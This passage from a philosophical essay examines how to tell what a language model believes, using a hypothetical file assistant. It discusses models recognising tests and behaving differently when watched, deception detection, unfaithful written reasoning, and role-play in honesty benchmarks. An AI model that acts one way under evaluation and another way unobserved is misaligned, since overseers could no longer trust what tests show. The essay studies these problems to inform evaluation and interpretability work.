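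### When is computing time a sacrifice?

In the rule for ritual, pB + s + v > c, the porter's time counts towards c because he would rather read or sleep. The company pays for the assistant's computing time, and the assistant gives up nothing by using it unless it wants something else that the time could have gone towards.

It is hard to say what a language model wants, if it wants anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that animals are easier to interpret, because we can be fairly sure that they want food, safety and mates. A dog that scratches at a cupboard, for example, probably believes there is food inside. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, and many combinations of the two fit the same action. Smith and his co-authors compare saying that a model wants to reduce the errors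 its training penalised to saying that every animal wants to pass on its genes, which isn't something animals think about.

Smolin and Wilder avoided the problem by telling the models the penalty for each mistake. This let them measure degrees of belief, but it couldn't show whether a model would give up anything it cared about.

An observer could set a task in which making copies leaves the assistant less time for its main goal. Suppose it has one hour to tidy as many folders as it can, and manages 60 without making copies but only 50 with them. If it skips every other optional step to save time and still makes the copies, they evidently take priority over some of the tidying. But the assistant could still be like either Ana, who fasts because she expects something from God, or Ben, who fasts because that is what a believer does. Training may have made copying a goal in itself, regardless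 of what the assistant believes about deleted files.

A model that only holds conversations provides even less evidence of what it believes. Smith and colleagues point out that the most convincing evidence of deceit is an action that contradicts what someone says, and that for such a model, speaking and acting are the same thing. When it contradicts itself, we have no obvious reason to take one statement rather than the other as its real view. The file assistant is a better subject because it can delete and copy files. But actions are persuasive partly because they are harder to fake than statements, and the assistant can issue a command to copy a file almost as easily as it can write that it has copied one.

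### Can a model act unobserved?

Developers often test AI models in fictional companies, so an assistant that appears to be working unobserved may be in a test. If it behaves differently when its surroundings look like a test, its conduct in tests is more like public worship than private prayer, because it shows how the assistant behaves when there are signs that it is being watched.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can recognise tests. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and chats that people had made public. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from ordinary use. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing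 would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones, so models released since then may do better still.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit because they asked the models directly. A model may not consider the question unprompted, just as a villager who could say, if asked, that someone might be listening may not think of it while praying. The researchers also had to assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. But they cite experiments in which altering internal states linked to test awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour, so awareness of being tested can affect conduct.

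An example with invented figures shows how much an assistant's ability to recognise tests could weaken the evidence from its behaviour. Suppose one assistant believes that people often want deleted files back, and copies files before deleting them 95% of the time. Another has only learned to copy files when somebody is checking, so it always does so when it recognises a test and does so 10% of the time otherwise. An observer starts out thinking that an assistant is equally likely to be either kind, then sees it copy files in a test. If the second kind never recognises tests, the likelihood ratio is 9.5, and the observer's probability that the assistant is the first kind should rise from 0.5 to 0.90. If the second kind recognises 80% of tests, it copies files in 82% of them. The ratio then falls to about 1.2, and the probability should rise to only 0.54.

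A devout person who prays alone also thinks somebody is watching, but this doesn't make the prayer weaker evidence of what they believe, because only someone who thinks God may exist would expect him to watch. By contrast, an assistant that copies files because its developers may be watching needs only a belief about its developers, not about the files.

### Learning to sound like a believer

The assistant may have learned its warning about deleted files from thousands of posts by people who lost their work. Several philosophers have argued that this kind of learning makes behaviour poor evidence of consciousness.

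In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) argue that if aliens behaved in sophisticated ways, we should assume they were conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to have consciousness when similarly capable creatures lacked it. But we can't, they argue, assume the same about a system designed to mimic the superficial features of consciousness. Their argument removes a reason for thinking that such a system is conscious, but doesn't prove that it isn't.

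Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call a related difficulty the "gaming problem" in an essay for the magazine Aeon, which YFile (2023) excerpted. A system without feelings can draw on human writing to reproduce the behaviour that persuades people it has feelings, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch says that nobody studying a mouse has to worry that it knows everything people find persuasive. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that a language model, unlike an animal, learns to act hurt by imitating creatures in pain.

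The argument applies only partly to belief. A system can copy the words of someone in pain without having anything that works like pain. But to imitate someone who knows where the company keeps its contracts, it has to keep finding them across hundreds of unfamiliar tasks. Something in the system must track where they are, and an interpretationist would call that a belief. Mimicry is a much stronger objection to treating "I am deeply convinced that backups matter" as evidence of conviction. If training on human writing would make a model produce that sentence equally often with or without the belief, the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way.

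People also learn creeds by imitation, and a child can recite one long before understanding it, so an observer looks for unrehearsed reactions, such as fear or shame after breaking a fast by accident. A language model may have learned even these reactions from novels and letters that describe them. Testing the model on a claim that hardly anyone has written about is more informative. When Smolin and Wilder asked about a particular patient or game of Werewolf, for instance, the models couldn't have found the answers by repeating what people usually say.

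Investigating how the imitation works might also help. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan imagines people learning how an AI agent produces its human-like behaviour. They might stop being concerned about the agent, like someone who hears a scream and then learns it was a recording. Or they might discover that the mimicry depends on mechanisms functionally equivalent to those behind human behaviour.

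### Playing a part

A model may also treat a description of a situation as a request for role-play. Smith and colleagues examined a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, in which the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The President asks whether everything is secure after an incident that only the agent knows about. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a piece of fiction ("I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight") in which the agent assures the President that all is well. MASK would count this as dishonest, though we wouldn't call a novelist a liar because one of her characters lies. When the researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real users.

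Other prompts seemed to change what the model believed. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and later said, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini usually still said that it was Qwen, though strong evidence against this could change its answer. After a MASK scenario, the same request almost always made it drop the role and give its real identity. Gemini also didn't keep to the assigned identity in the same way when it had been told to *pretend* to be Qwen, or when the character was much less plausible. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini outright that it was Qwen had probably changed its belief.

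This is reasonable evidence, but models are unusually easy to mislead about their own identity. Gemini has only its training and its prompt to go on when identifying which model it is. The file assistant can check whether a folder is empty, so a false statement about the folder should influence it less.

Even a plainly false answer can have an innocent explanation. In another of their examples, a user tells Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and says the correct answer will help him build a weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt his plan. An observer who saw only the letter might think Gemma was ignorant or trying to fool the user, but the explanation makes both unlikely.

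We can see how a human actor lives outside the theatre. It is less clear when a language model isn't playing a part, because its usual manner as a helpful assistant may be a part too.

### Who would hold the belief?

Suppose a user persuades the file assistant in one conversation that backups are pointless, but it keeps making them in every other conversation. Whether it has contradicted itself depends on what we count as one believer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates.

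| Possible believer | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The design and numerical settings that all its conversations share | It behaves too differently across conversations to fit one set of beliefs |
| A piece of hardware | A machine running the model for some period | One conversation can pass between machines, and one machine can handle many conversations |
| One conversation | The model as it runs in a single conversation, on any hardware | The company may switch models partway through |
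| A thread | A series of such runs, each taking over the conversation from the last | Several different models may make up one believer |
| A persona | A character such as the helpful assistant, within one conversation or across many | Different conversations can give the same character contradictory information |

Chalmers prefers the thread because it lasts as long as the conversation. Birch doubts that a mind continues through the conversation, because a language model produces text roughly a word at a time and, in his view, only the transcript and the model's fixed settings connect one step with the next. He calls the character that users seem to meet a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

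Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores the results of processing earlier words and draws on them at each new step. In Llama 3 70B, predicting what comes after 100 earlier pieces of text uses 8 × 80 × 100, or 64,000, connections to these stored results, each carrying 128 numbers. They think this supports treating one conversation as the believer. The steps are closely linked, but Birch answers that a new copy of the model could rebuild the same stored results from the transcript, so they may not add a separate kind of continuity.

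Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously, partly because of experiments in which models trained to write insecure code went on to behave like a broadly "evil" character in situations unrelated to code. If a character's dispositions can persist across settings, its conduct in one conversation is evidence about what it will do in the next.

Asking a model the same question in sixteen fresh conversations questions one believer sixteen times if the believer is the trained model, but sixteen believers once each if every conversation is a separate believer. In the second case, the believers share the same training and have had no contact with each other. Their agreement helps to predict what a seventeenth would say, but it doesn't show what one of them thinks after an hour with a persuasive user. A company whose assistant is deleting files needs to know about the assistant in that particular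 conversation.

### Is written reasoning like a private diary?

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is only partly private. Users often don't read it, but developers do, and they sometimes train on it, as Sutradhar and Roger did. If the assistant writes "people usually want these back, so I'll copy them first", that looks like the kind of private evidence we seldom have about a person, but it is more like Mother Teresa's private letters, which she wrote for her confessors.

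Smith and colleagues think a model's written statement that it intends to deceive is usually unambiguous. They also note that today's models struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing down the steps, so their written reasoning is well worth reading. But they cite research by Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) showing that this reasoning doesn't always faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer.

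For example, according to Li and colleagues, the research group Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in up to a third of runs in some tests. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model may have become better at recognising tests, or just more inclined to write about them.

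A remark in a model's reasoning that it is being tested is stronger evidence that it recognised the test than the lack of a remark is that it didn't. Suppose the remark appears in 40% of cases where the model recognises a test, and never otherwise. If it appears, an observer can be sure that the model recognised the test. If it doesn't, an observer who initially put the chance of recognition at 50% should still put it at about 38%.

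Written reasoning can also include a reason that made no difference to what the assistant did. The assistant may mention the risk of losing files when it would have copied them anyway. To check, the company could tell it that another system already saves everything each hour and see whether the copying stops. Smolin and Wilder found that models' answers depend partly on the reasoning they have just written, but that reasoning may still leave out other things that affect the answers.

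### What a variety of tests can add

Running more tests can make up for the weakness of each one, but doesn't always. An assistant that is only playing a careful employee might pass five tests as easily as one. The other four would then add no evidence about what it believes, much as a second week of bedtime prayers adds little evidence of belief to the first.

The tests therefore need to rule out other explanations. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors, and isn't trying to make the owner believe anything. The company could similarly test its assistant for habit by giving it exact duplicates of other files, or files full of passwords that it would be dangerous to store twice. An assistant acting from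 habit will copy them all, while one that acts on the risk of losing something should skip the duplicates and at least hesitate over the passwords.

Asking the assistant to stop role-playing can help show whether it was doing so, and records of ordinary work reduce the worry that it recognised a test. None of these checks is decisive, but if an assistant passed them all, its behaviour would be hard to explain as habit, role-play or a performance for testers.

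Smith and his co-authors say that asking a model the same question in several different ways is often enough to identify its ordinary beliefs. This is much less reliable if the model is keeping up a lie, because a competent liar's answers will agree with each other. The ministers in Dennett and LaScola's study kept their answers consistent in this way for years.

### Looking for attitudes inside the model

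Researchers can also examine the inside of a language model much more thoroughly than a living brain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using this access to identify propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that something is the case. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes.

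Knowing which concepts are active in an AI system isn't enough to tell what it believes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the complete claim it represents isn't enough either, because the system may believe the claim, want it to be true or only suppose it for the sake of argument. When the file assistant represents the claim that people often want deleted files back, it may believe this, or it may be representing what its employer thinks.

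Chalmers connects his proposal with a debate from the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person. We nearly always have to judge other people's beliefs as Davidson's interpreter does, from behaviour. A researcher with full access to a language model is closer to Lewis's interpreter, but still has to decide which physical facts amount to a belief.

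Researchers can't easily settle that by experiment. To build a belief detector, they need examples of models that have a belief and models that don't, and they usually choose them by looking at behaviour. If some of the models that seemed to have the belief were playing a role, the detector may learn to recognise role-play. Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid this by training known beliefs into models, but concluded that researchers would still have to check whether the training had worked, using much the same methods as for any other belief.

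Failing to find a belief represented inside a model may not show that the model lacks it. Dennett argued against Fodor that a pattern in behaviour needn't be represented anywhere inside the system. For example, a chess program may often make a particular kind of attack even though nothing in it represents that kind of attack and each move comes from a search through the possibilities.

Chalmers suggests using a broader category than ordinary belief, which lets researchers set aside whether AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This is a sensible way to begin, but with such a low standard, many states that differ greatly in how they guide conduct and respond to evidence would count as beliefs. The standard also wouldn't be enough to identify belief in belief. A thermostat can represent the temperature,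 but to value believing that it is 70 degrees, it would also have to represent beliefs. Researchers logging the file assistant's attitudes would need to distinguish "people often want deleted files back" from "it is good to believe that people often want deleted files back", and to show which of the two led it to make the copies.
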